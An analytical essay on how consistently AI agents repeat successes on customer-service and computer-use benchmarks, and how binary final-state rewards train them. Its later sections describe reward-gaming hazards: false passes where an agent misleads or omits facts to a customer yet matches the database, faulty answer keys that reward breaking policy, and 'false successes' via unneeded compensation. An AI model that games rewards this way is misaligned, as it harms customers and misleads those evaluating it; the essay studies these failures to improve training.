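Two models with the same success rate on single attempts can differ widely in how often they repeat a success. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, or 10,140 trials per model. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT desk, and staff support at a consulting firm, with about 100 tasks in each. GPT-5.4-mini simulated the customer in every trial. Both it and nearly all the agents generated their words partly at random, so either side of the conversation could vary.

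The published pass^20 figures mix two estimators, so the number of tasks that a model passed on all 20 trials is a fairer comparison:

| Model | pass^1 | Passed all 20 | Passed some | Passed none | Success after a success | Success after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 85% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 94% | 9% |
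| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 77% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 74% | 28% |

The last two columns estimate how a second attempt at the same task would go, based on the published standard errors. For GPT-6 Astra, the standard error of pass^1 is 2.03 percentage points. Squaring it and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the observed success rates across tasks, 0.209. Adding the square of pass^1 gives the average squared success rate, 0.549. Correcting for the limited number of trials gives a pass^2 of (20 × 0.549 − 0.583)/19, or 0.547. The chance of a second success after a first is 0.547/0.583, or 94 percent. The chance of a success after a failure is (0.583 − 0.547)/(1 − 0.583), or about 9 percent.

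### Two ways to succeed 58 percent of the time

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass^1, 58.31 and 57.37 percent. But GPT-6 Astra had the same result on all 20 trials for 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 99. On the tasks with mixed results, each model succeeded about half the time.

If an agent mishandles a bank employee's request for access to an application, asking again will rarely help with GPT-6 Astra but will help almost one time in three with Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 would therefore be the better choice if someone can recognise a failure and undo it before trying again, for example by having the agent work on a copy of the records. GPT-6 Astra would be better for unsupervised work, provided the company can tell which requests it handles well.

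Inconsistency like Kimi-K3's can also lead to unequal treatment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that approves a refund request in three out of five attempts. Two customers with identical requests could get different answers, which might damage the airline's reputation or expose it to legal claims.

A company could find out fairly easily which requests GPT-6 Astra can handle by trying each kind once on a copy of its database. It could then send the agent only the kinds that the agent got right. On ThinkingBox, the next attempt at a task selected this way succeeds 94 percent of the time, though real requests of one kind differ more than repeated trials of one task do. Sorting by department wouldn't be enough, because the model's success rate was 72 percent in retail and between 47 and 61 percent in the other domains.

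### Inconsistency without a customer

Agents are also inconsistent on tasks without a simulated user. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 software repair trials with three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings. Unit tests determined whether each repair worked.

DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4 percent of single attempts in one harness, with a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. Devstral-2, a stronger model, succeeded on 63.5 percent of single attempts in the other harness, with a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then followed different strategies.

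Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the simpler harness from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, and its results still varied between runs. Devstral-2's rate hardly changed.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, completed about 78 percent of OSWorld's desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent in all ten. The agent therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42 percent of the tasks.

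The team looked for the causes by changing one condition at a time and running each task three times. They first removed the randomness from three smaller models, including the small differences that arise when a server processes several requests together. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen's pass^1 under these settings was 29.3 percent, well above its pass^3, so many of its successes still didn't repeat. Giving the agents a fixed plan to reuse in every run brought Qwen's pass^3 back to about its original level.

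Small differences on the screen may explain some of the remaining variation. With cosmetic changes to the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, though the drop wasn't statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5 was almost unaffected.

### Are newer models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks that remained after removing the faulty ones, and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and working with files. They conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years but reliability improved only slightly.

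Their definition of reliability deliberately leaves out accuracy. It combines the consistency of an agent's results, how well the agent can predict its own success, and how well it copes with rewordings and technical faults. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the consistency of outcomes on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half of the time.

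Two generations of GPT models show how much the definition matters. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5 percent and 0.829 for the newer model. Accuracy rose by 19 points, while consistency rose by only 0.034.

These scores also show roughly how pass^k changed. The paper describes five runs per task, but the figures for both models fit three runs. GPT-5.2's accuracy corresponds to 47 successes in 78 trials, and its consistency corresponds to mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks, so it must have passed 12 or 13 tasks on all three runs. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 tasks and passed 18 or 19 on all three runs. Pass^3 therefore rose from 46 or 50 percent to about 70 percent.

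The newer model improved mainly on tasks that the older one had always failed. It was almost as likely as the older model to give mixed results, which supports the claim that consistency is improving slowly. But an airline would have seen a large improvement, because many more requests succeeded every time. The size of that improvement is uncertain because there are only 26 tasks.

Stanford's AIMS lab, which publishes recorded trials from the airline, retail and telephone-support domains, marks the benchmark as saturated on its *tau2-bench* page. Saturation usually means the best agents score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to separate them. Agents that are near-perfect on single attempts can still have room to improve at higher k. With a pass^1 of 95 percent, pass^8 could be from 66 to 95 percent. The banking domain in τ³-bench was far from saturated in March 2026, when the best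 agent's pass^1 was about a quarter and its pass^k could be no higher.

### Grading errors that repeat, and errors that don't

A wrong answer key usually lowers pass^k without making an agent look inconsistent. If 5 of 50 tasks have keys that require breaking the policy, a perfect agent will score 90 percent whether k is 1, 8 or 20. If an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, those tasks raise pass^k at every k.

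Random grading errors distort pass^k more as k grows. If the grader wrongly fails 2 percent of good trials, independently of one another, each task's θ is multiplied by 0.98 and pass^k by 0.98^k. This factor is 0.85 for k = 8 and 0.67 for k = 20.

The following table shows what would happen to a perfect agent under three kinds of fault. Each fault lowers its pass^1 by the same two points:

| Fault | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass^20 |
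|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong on 2% of tasks | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| The grader wrongly fails a random 2% of trials | 98% | 85% | 67% |
| On 4% of tasks, the key accepts only one of two equally good endings, and the agent reaches each half of the time | 98% | 96% | 96% |

Correcting a pass^k score therefore requires knowing both the overall rate of false fails and whether they occur on the same tasks each time.

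Random false passes matter much less. If an agent can't do a task and the grader wrongly passes 2 percent of its trials, the chance of eight false passes in a row is negligible. False passes raise pass^k substantially only when they recur on the same task, as when an agent repeatedly misleads the customer but leaves the right records.

ThinkingBox counts technical errors as failures, so if they are independent, they have the same effect as random false fails. Technical errors ended 63 (0.7 percent) of the 9,157 conversations that Li and colleagues examined in an audit of the simulated user.

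The ThinkingBox counts also help to separate the agent's failures from the grader's. GPT-6 Astra failed every trial on 147 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 31. At least 116 of the 147 tasks therefore had an answer key that an agent could match, so impossible tasks can't be the main explanation for GPT-6 Astra's failures. GPT-6 Astra wasn't necessarily wrong on all 116, though, because a faulty key might reward an agent that sometimes breaks the rules.

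Kimi-K3's inconsistency is even harder to attribute to the grader. Of the 507 tasks, Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 and GPT-6 Astra passed 231 every time, so at least 132 tasks must belong to both groups. Kimi-K3 sometimes failed those tasks, even though the grader and the simulated user did not prevent GPT-6 Astra from passing them 20 times in a row. The most likely cause is Kimi-K3 itself, although a less reliable server or different replies from the simulated user could have contributed.

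### The airline tasks with and without their errors

Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench does not make agents look more consistent on average, which suggests that grading errors did not cause most of the inconsistency. Princeton lists scores for 13 agents on the original 50 tasks and for 13 on the remaining 26. Average accuracy is 44 percent on the original set and 62 percent on the cleaned one, but average outcome consistency is 0.52 on both.

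These pages use an older formula than the final paper does. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that a mistake in the older formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. A consistency of 0.52 therefore means that the average agent had the same result in every run on 52 percent of the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average success rate by 18 points but left this share unchanged.

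At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 51.6 percent and a consistency of 0.44 on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. On the 26 cleaned tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 67.7 percent and 0.538. With five runs per task, the consistency scores correspond to the same result in every run on 22 of the 50 tasks and 14 of the 26.

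If both pages use the same runs, the difference between them shows that the model passed 41 of 120 trials on the 24 faulty tasks, with mixed results on 16 of those tasks. So a faulty task doesn't necessarily produce a consistent failure. The instructions may allow several final states, or the agent may break a rule in some runs and happen to match the incorrect answer key.

Across all 13 agents, the same subtraction gives a success rate of about 25 percent on the faulty tasks, compared with 62 percent on the cleaned tasks. Agents got the same result in every run on about half of the faulty tasks, nearly the same share as on the cleaned tasks. On these airline tasks, grading and specification errors explain much of the low accuracy but almost none of the average inconsistency. This comparison assumes that both lists cover the same agents, and the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty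 as well as in grading.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that cleaning the benchmark did not reliably improve consistency, but it did improve the match between agents' confidence and their results. An agent that does a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Clearer instructions

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguity more directly. They rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state the conditions that the grading script checked, while trying not to give away how to do the task. They then ran three models three times on each version:

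| Model | Original pass^1 | Original pass^3 | Clarified pass^1 | Clarified pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Both measures rose for every model, but pass^3 can rise because the tasks have become easier. Dividing pass^3 by pass^1 gives the chance that two more attempts succeed after one success. This chance rose from 79 to 85 percent for GPT-5 and from 87 to 92 percent for Claude, but fell from 70 to 69 percent for Kimi.

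By this measure, clarification removed about a quarter of GPT-5's inconsistency after a success, nearly two-fifths of Claude's and none of Kimi's. These shares probably overstate the effect of unfair grading, because a careful agent might have worked out some of the added details, and a clearer instruction can help even when the original was fair.

The team also let agents retry up to five times with feedback from a simulated user who could see the grading results. Kimi's pass^3 was 63.4 percent with specific feedback and 49.6 percent when the agent learned only that it had failed. Each run includes all its retries, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary pass^3. They still suggest that an agent could avoid some failures by asking what the user wants, although a real user can't always tell that something has gone wrong.

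### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

A simulated user can cause a failure by inventing a fact, forgetting a request or accepting something its instructions rule out. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user in τ-bench's retail domain had an error rate of 40 percent and a critical error rate of 12 percent. In the new telephone-support domain, the rates were 16 and 6 percent. They attribute the improvement to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and provides facts the language model would otherwise have to make up.

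Suppose every critical error by the customer makes the agent fail. An otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 0.88^8, or 36 percent, if the errors occurred at random in 12 percent of retail conversations, and 88 percent if they always occurred in the same 12 percent of tasks. The true effect could be smaller in both cases, because an agent may recover from the customer's mistake.

The telephone-support results suggest that a simulated user's mistakes are only part of what makes conversations difficult. When the agent controlled the phone itself, with no customer involved, pass^1 was about 20 points higher than when it had to guide the customer. The simulated user's critical error rate of 6 percent could explain less than a third of that gap.

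Li and colleagues audited the simulated user in ThinkingBox more closely. They took 1,000 conversations from each of 15 runs and collected all 19,390 replies the simulated user generated after its opening request. Two language models judged whether each reply was grounded in the customer's instructions and the earlier conversation. A reply was ungrounded if it contradicted them or added an unsupported claim that could change what the agent should do. When the judges disagreed, they debated the case for up to five rounds.

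The judges flagged 6.33 percent of the replies. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies without knowing which were which. One confirmed 32 of the 60 flags and the other confirmed 30, but both agreed with the judges on all 60 unflagged replies. If about half of all the flags were false alarms, the true error rate would be roughly 3 percent. It could be somewhat higher, because a sample of 60 unflagged replies is too small to rule out a small share of missed errors.

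For pass^k, the number of conversations with a flawed reply matters more than the total number of flawed replies. In 5,843 of the 15,000 conversations, the simulated user never spoke again after the opening request. The judges flagged at least one reply in 895 conversations (6 percent). If half of those flags were wrong, about 3 percent of conversations contained an invented or contradictory statement. In the worst case, where these errors occurred at random and always caused a failure, a perfect agent would pass all 20 trials on 54 percent of tasks.

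That worst case affects some models more than others. The judges flagged 9 replies in Claude Opus 5's 1,000 conversations, 53 in GPT-5.4's and 303 in GPT-5.2's. Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may therefore have come from the simulated user. But an agent can also provoke these errors by asking for information that the customer doesn't have. Nobody checked whether the human reviewers would have confirmed the same share of flags for each model. The audit also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Kimi-K3.

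Qwen3.6-27B provides the clearest evidence that agents are inconsistent even without such errors. The judges flagged only six replies in its 1,000 conversations. In the full experiment, the model had mixed results on 386 of the 507 tasks and passed only 12 every time.

### Should a changeable customer count?

Li and colleagues treat variation in the customer's wording as part of what they want to measure, and describe their results as robustness to a range of user interactions. This makes sense for customer service, because a company can't require its customers to use the same words. An agent that cancels the right order after one phrasing and the wrong order after another is unreliable, even if it always responds the same way to identical text.

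Sensitivity to wording also differs between models. When Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased the airline requests, GPT-5.2 kept 87 percent of its original accuracy, and GPT-5.5 lost none. Scripting the customer's messages would hide that difference, and it would be impractical in a real conversation because the customer's next answer depends on what the agent asks.

But some variation makes the grading unfair, such as an invented order number that leads a careful agent to the wrong record. A failure should count if the ground-truth state is still right for what the customer actually said, because the agent should be able to handle that variation. Otherwise, the trial is weak evidence about the agent.

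By this standard, a customer's mistake can be a fair part of the test. If a customer wrongly claims to be a Gold member, the agent can check the database, and the correct outcome stays the same. ThinkingBox's customers always cooperate, so it leaves out most such situations. Its pass^20 scores include some unfair failures caused by the simulated user, but they may still be higher than agents would achieve with confused or impatient people.

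A benchmark could deliberately include customers who make mistakes by writing the mistake into the customer's instructions and choosing the ground-truth state to match. Reviewers could then exclude trials in which the simulated user departed from its instructions in a way that made the ground-truth state wrong. They would need to review both successful and failed trials, preferably without knowing which were which, because if they reviewed only failures, every exclusion would raise the agent's score.

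## Can an all-or-nothing final-state reward train an agent?

A benchmark with simulated customers, a resettable database and an automatic final-state check can also be used to train agents, because it can produce and grade thousands of trials without a person. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in well-rewarded trials more likely. A binary final-state reward gives no reward for individual steps, only a 1 or 0 for the whole trial when it ends.

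An airline conversation may contain twenty messages and tool calls, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them mattered. The training program therefore treats everything the agent wrote in a trial alike. If an agent looks up the right booking and then cancels the wrong one, training makes both actions a little less likely. The method works only on average, because the lookup also occurs in successful trials, which make it more likely again, while the wrong cancellation occurs only in failures.

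### Eight attempts at the same task

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues developed for a mathematics model in 2024. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, applied it to τ-bench in these steps:

1. The agent makes eight trials of one task, each with a fresh database and a new conversation.
2. The final-state check gives each trial a reward r of 1 or 0.
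3. The program calculates each trial's advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, from the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. It raises the probability of what the agent wrote in trials with a positive advantage and lowers it in trials with a negative one. It skips the customer's messages and the tool results, since the agent didn't write them.
5. It limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

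For a binary reward, the advantages depend only on the number of successes in the group:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on training. If all eight trials have the same result, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

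If an agent passes a task with probability θ, the chance that a group of eight independent attempts is mixed, with both passes and failures, is 1 − θ^8 − (1 − θ)^8. This is about 0.99 at θ = 0.5, but only 0.34 at θ = 0.05 or 0.95, and 0.08 at θ = 0.01. Tasks that the agent nearly always fails or passes therefore waste most of the computing time spent on them.

Developers reduce this waste by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate desktop software, ran eight trials of each of 172 tasks and kept the 74 with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. Developers can also discard a group with identical rewards and run a different one.

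### What the ThinkingBox reward taught

Li and colleagues did both in their main training run. The training tasks were separate from the 507 in the benchmark. For each candidate task, the team ran the untrained model several times and estimated how likely θ was to fall in each of five bands. They dropped tasks whose most likely band was below 0.08 or at least 0.90, which left 187. They also had GPT-5.4 attempt the candidates to test whether they were solvable.

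Training on these tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass^1 on the benchmark from 51.70 to 60.78 percent. The gain ranged from about 4 points in retail to 14.5 points at the bank's IT desk. The trained model scored above GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, but the margins are small compared with the standard errors of 1.6 to 2.0 points.

Two runs that used less compute trained the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. These runs did not replace uninformative groups, but Qwen3.6-27B still rose from 32.94 to 53.17 percent and Qwen3.5-9B from 5.65 to 13.33 percent. The method has limits, since the 9B model remained below 5 percent in three of the five domains.

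One language model played the customer in training and another played it in the test, so the agents hadn't simply adapted to one simulated user. But training used the same sandbox as the test, so the gains are evidence of progress on new tasks in a familiar setting. They don't show how an agent would do with another company's software.

### From τ-bench to other domains

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, had shown in August 2025 that this kind of training could work with a simulated user in the loop. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations, then ran GRPO on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model were:

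| Benchmark | Original model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 50.2% | 58.2% | 67.3% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The first two rows measure performance on the tasks used for training, and the next two come from revised versions of the same domains. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which also trains on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, describes its airline result as a seen-task setting and not as generalization. Telephone support is the fairer test, and there GRPO gained 9 points over the imitation stage but only 3.5 over the original model. The smaller models gained about 3 points over their originals.

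The imitation stage still helped. Without it, GRPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench scores but left its score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks at about 19 percent. With both stages, that score reached 28.4 percent.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, report GRPO results for newer models and a separate set of training tasks. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 60.5 to 75.0 percent on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The older Qwen3-8B rose from 45.6 to 67.5 percent in retail but stayed at 36.8 percent in telephone support. There, the model often tried to operate the customer's phone itself instead of telling the customer what to do, and repeated the mistake until the trial failed.

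### Should two refunds out of three earn something?

Partial credit could help with tasks the agent never completes. Suppose a customer needs three refunds. If the agent gets two right in four trials and none right in another four, a binary reward gives all eight trials 0. A reward of one third per refund gives the better four trials a positive advantage, so the agent can learn to issue two refunds correctly before it manages all three.

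Partial credit is risky because a half-finished job may be worse than none. Moving a passenger to another airline might require the agent to cancel one reservation and make another, each worth half a point. Suppose that in three trials the agent only cancels, and in five it does nothing. The three cancellations get an advantage of +1.29, and training makes the agent more likely to leave passengers without a flight. With a binary reward, all eight trials would score zero, so the group would provide no training signal.

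Zhao and colleagues make a related argument for the binary reward. They say that rewarding correct formatting or successful tool calls can discourage a model from trial and error, and that an agent rewarded only for completing tasks can't earn points for how it formats its calls.

Other developers add step-level rewards. *EnvFactory* (2026), which generates training environments, uses

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length,

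where R_traj measures how well the tool calls match a reference list, R_state compares the final states and P_length penalises long sequences of calls. The paper's reason is that neither the reference list nor the final state can determine correctness alone. However, the comparison with a list brings back the penalty for harmless differences. *Agent World Model* (2026) makes a smaller addition. It ends a trial with a reward of −1 as soon as a tool call has the wrong format, and otherwise judges the outcome.

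*CM2* (2026) replaces the final-state check with a checklist so it can train on conversations without a verifiable outcome. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench than one trained only by imitation. This shows that checklists are useful, but not whether they are better than a binary reward.

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on τ-bench's airline tasks and tested it on τ²-bench's. The turn-level method in the table can give each turn its own advantage by comparing it with the same turn in the other trials:

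| Training | Steps | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% | not reported |
| Ordinary GRPO, final reward only | 480 | 54.0% | 30% |
| Turn-level GRPO, final reward only | 60 | 68.0% | 44% |
| Turn-level GRPO with intuitive step rewards | 187 | 54.0% | 28% |
| Turn-level method with calibrated step rewards | not reported | 69.5% | 53% |

The intuitive rewards gave 1 point for an action in the answer key, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other write. But lookups were equally common in successful and failed trials, so rewarding them did not help the model learn to succeed. Writes outside the answer key were more common in failed trials. The calibrated version gave nothing for lookups and subtracted 0.1 for those writes.

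The 14-point gap between the third and fourth rows shouldn't be attributed entirely to partial credit. Modecrua and colleagues say a lower learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update, explains 70 percent of it. Ordinary GRPO also ran eight times as long as the turn-level version. The 1.5-point advantage of calibrated rewards over the final reward alone is too small to mean much with 50 tasks. The gain in pass^4 looks larger, but 50 tasks with four trials each can't produce a result of 53 percent, so that figure must combine several tests or contain an error. The paper describes the training and test tasks as non-overlapping, but they may be more similar than that suggests because τ²-bench inherited its airline domain from τ-bench.

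Chen, Ding and colleagues use another method to learn from tasks that the agent always fails. When all the trials in a group fail, a copy of the model with access to the grading criteria reviews one of them and finds the step that ruined it. A second copy rewrites that step, and a third checks that the agent could have chosen the new step based on what it had seen. The trial then continues, still with a binary reward, and if it succeeds it replaces a failure in the group.

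This method raised Qwen3-8B's pass^1 in telephone support to 61.4 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for GRPO alone. The number of tasks it passed on all four trials rose from 12 to 36 out of 114. These results suggest that GRPO failed there because it had too few useful successes to learn from, not because the score was all-or-nothing.

For now, a binary reward is the better default for tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds. Partial credit makes more sense when each step is useful on its own, as with three unrelated refunds. It should never score a harmful half-finished state higher than an untouched database.

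### What false passes teach

During training, a false pass receives the same advantage as a proper success. For example, on tasks that require a refusal, training reinforces silence as strongly as a proper explanation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* identifies these refusal tasks as where scoring by outcome and by behaviour diverge, and τ²-bench has many of them.

Zhao and colleagues widened this gap by removing the string search from the training reward, after finding that it hindered learning correct tool use. An agent could then earn the reward by making the right return for Mei Davis without telling her the two savings. Their results don't suggest that the models stopped helping customers. The models transferred fewer conversations to human staff as training went on, and in one published example the trained agent explained the options and asked for confirmation, which the original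 agent had not done. But one example doesn't show how often the trained agents omitted or misstated facts.

On most tasks, the ThinkingBox reward also gives an agent no incentive to describe its changes more truthfully. If passing trials in training had faults as often as those in Cao and colleagues' audit, the reward would reinforce many faults along with the correct database changes.

Chen, Ding and colleagues provide direct evidence that bad successes can damage training. When they removed the check on the rewritten steps in one experiment, some corrected trials succeeded by using information from the grading criteria that the agent couldn't have known. On a set of navigation tasks, pass^1 fell to 26.0 percent, below the 35.3 percent for ordinary GRPO, and pass^4 fell from 24.7 to 7.3 percent. The final outcomes were right, unlike in the usual false passes, but the model learned from behaviour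 that it couldn't properly repeat, and this problem didn't show up in the reward.

Another hazard is that a wrong answer key, which would lower a score in a benchmark, teaches the agent to break the rules when it is used in training. Zhao and colleagues and Modecrua and colleagues trained on the original τ-bench airline tasks, including those whose keys require a travel certificate that the policy forbids. If one trial in eight breaks the policy and matches such a key, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the seven that obey the policy get −0.38.

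Random grading errors do the most harm on very easy or very hard tasks. If an agent can't do a task and the grader wrongly passes 2 percent of its trials, about 15 percent of groups will contain at least one false pass. A false pass that is the only pass in its group gets the largest possible advantage. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty reduces both this problem and wasted computing time.

A customer may also be satisfied for the wrong reason. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a "false success" when an agent resolves a problem with unnecessary compensation or a needlessly long conversation. Their main reward is a simulated customer's satisfaction, which generous compensation can easily raise. They therefore add scores for each turn and a compensation penalty that grows when the agent exceeds its budget. An exact database match would already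 reject an unauthorised voucher, so this problem is a stronger argument against satisfaction scores than against final-state checks.

### Does training make success repeatable?

Li and colleagues don't give pass^20 for their trained models. Their standard errors allow an estimate of pass^2, however, by the calculation used earlier for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Success after a success, before and after training | Two attempts disagree, before and after training |
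|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% → 84% | 27% → 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63% → 81% | 24% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35% → 58% | 7% → 11% |

The two larger models became more successful and more consistent. The smallest model became less consistent because it began to succeed occasionally on tasks it had always failed.

Zhao and colleagues also saw the share of training tasks with eight successes out of eight rise steadily, while the share with none fell. The first of these shares is pass^8 on the training tasks. The GRPO results of Chen, Ding and colleagues show the same direction on separate test tasks. Here the pass@k and pass^k columns are averages over k from 1 to 4:

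| Model and τ²-bench domain | pass^1 | Average pass@k | Average pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 45.6% → 67.5% | 71.9% → 80.9% | 35.5% → 50.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 31.0% → 46.5% | 50.5% → 57.5% | 16.0% → 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, telephone support | 36.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 55.5% | 21.5% → 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 60.5% → 75.0% | 73.0% → 82.5% | 47.0% → 63.0% |

Pass^k rose wherever pass^1 did. Pass@k rose less, which suggests that much of the improvement came from turning occasional successes into frequent ones. Some probably came from tasks the model could hardly do before. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise concludes that training can extend what agents are able to solve on tasks that combine several uses of tools.

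### Training for pass^k itself

Ordinary training doesn't aim at pass^k, but one could. The derivative of θ^k is kθ^(k−1), so a change that raises θ by a small amount raises θ^k by kθ^(k−1) times as much. For pass@k, *RSPO* (2025) derives the opposite weighting, k(1 − θ)^(k−1). These weights determine how strongly each task influences training:

| θ | pass^1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | GRPO with 8 trials |
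|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 5.6 | almost 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | almost 0 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The GRPO column is the expected value of √(p̂(1 − p̂)) divided by θ(1 − θ), where p̂ is the share of successes in the group. This calculation leaves out GRPO's limits on update size and drift. The value is the same for a task with a θ of 0.05 as for one with a θ of 0.95, so GRPO favours neither pass@k nor pass^k.

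Training for pass^8 would give difficult tasks almost no weight. A task with a success rate θ of 0.9 would have about 2,200 times the weight of one with a θ of 0.3. The simplest version would reward a group of eight trials only if all of them succeeded, which would happen about once in 15,000 groups at θ = 0.3. The agent would therefore have little chance of improving enough at such a task for the objective to have much effect.

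Both pass^1 and pass^k reach their maximum when the agent always succeeds on every task, so the choice between them only affects which tasks training improves first, and which it improves at the expense of others. This trade-off can arise because an update that helps with one task can hurt another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training for pass@k can lower pass@1 in this way, since it gives extra weight to tasks with low success rates. Conversely, training for pass^k could make an agent worse at difficult tasks while it perfects easy ones. A sensible compromise would be to train on the ordinary reward first and shift towards pass^k once most tasks have a high θ.

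Several methods optimise pass@k, including *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), but there seems to be no published method that trains tool-using agents directly on pass^k. The closest results come from related problems. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) changes how much credit GRPO gives to passages that a mathematics model writes with high confidence. This raised the worst score among 32 answers by 6.1 points for one model and 7.8 for another. When answers are marked only right or wrong, that score is the same as pass^32. *CARM* (2026), which uses a similar measure, warns that a higher average doesn't mean every problem improved.

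*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) penalises an agent during training for choosing different actions when the same tools have different names or formats. The trained agents coped better with interfaces they hadn't seen. That should help when a company renames its tools, but the paper doesn't test whether an agent repeats its successes under identical conditions. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) reports higher pass^k, which does measure this, and attributes the improvement to its training conversations rather than a special objective.

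Details of the training method can also change pass^k without much effect on pass^1, so developers who choose between training runs by pass^1 alone can miss the difference. Chen, Ding and colleagues give extra weight to the words that turned a failed trial into a success. In telephone support, this weighting raised pass^1 from 60.5 to 61.4 percent and pass^4 from 20.2 to 31.6 percent.

The usual way of selecting tasks may also hurt reliability. Li and colleagues dropped tasks with an estimated θ of 0.90 or more because the model had little left to learn from them. That is reasonable for pass^1, but increasing a task's θ from 0.90 to 0.99 raises its pass^20 from 12 to 82 percent. Learning such improvements from a binary reward takes many trials, because at θ = 0.99 an agent needs about 13 groups of eight trials, or roughly 100 conversations, to produce one group that contains a failure.
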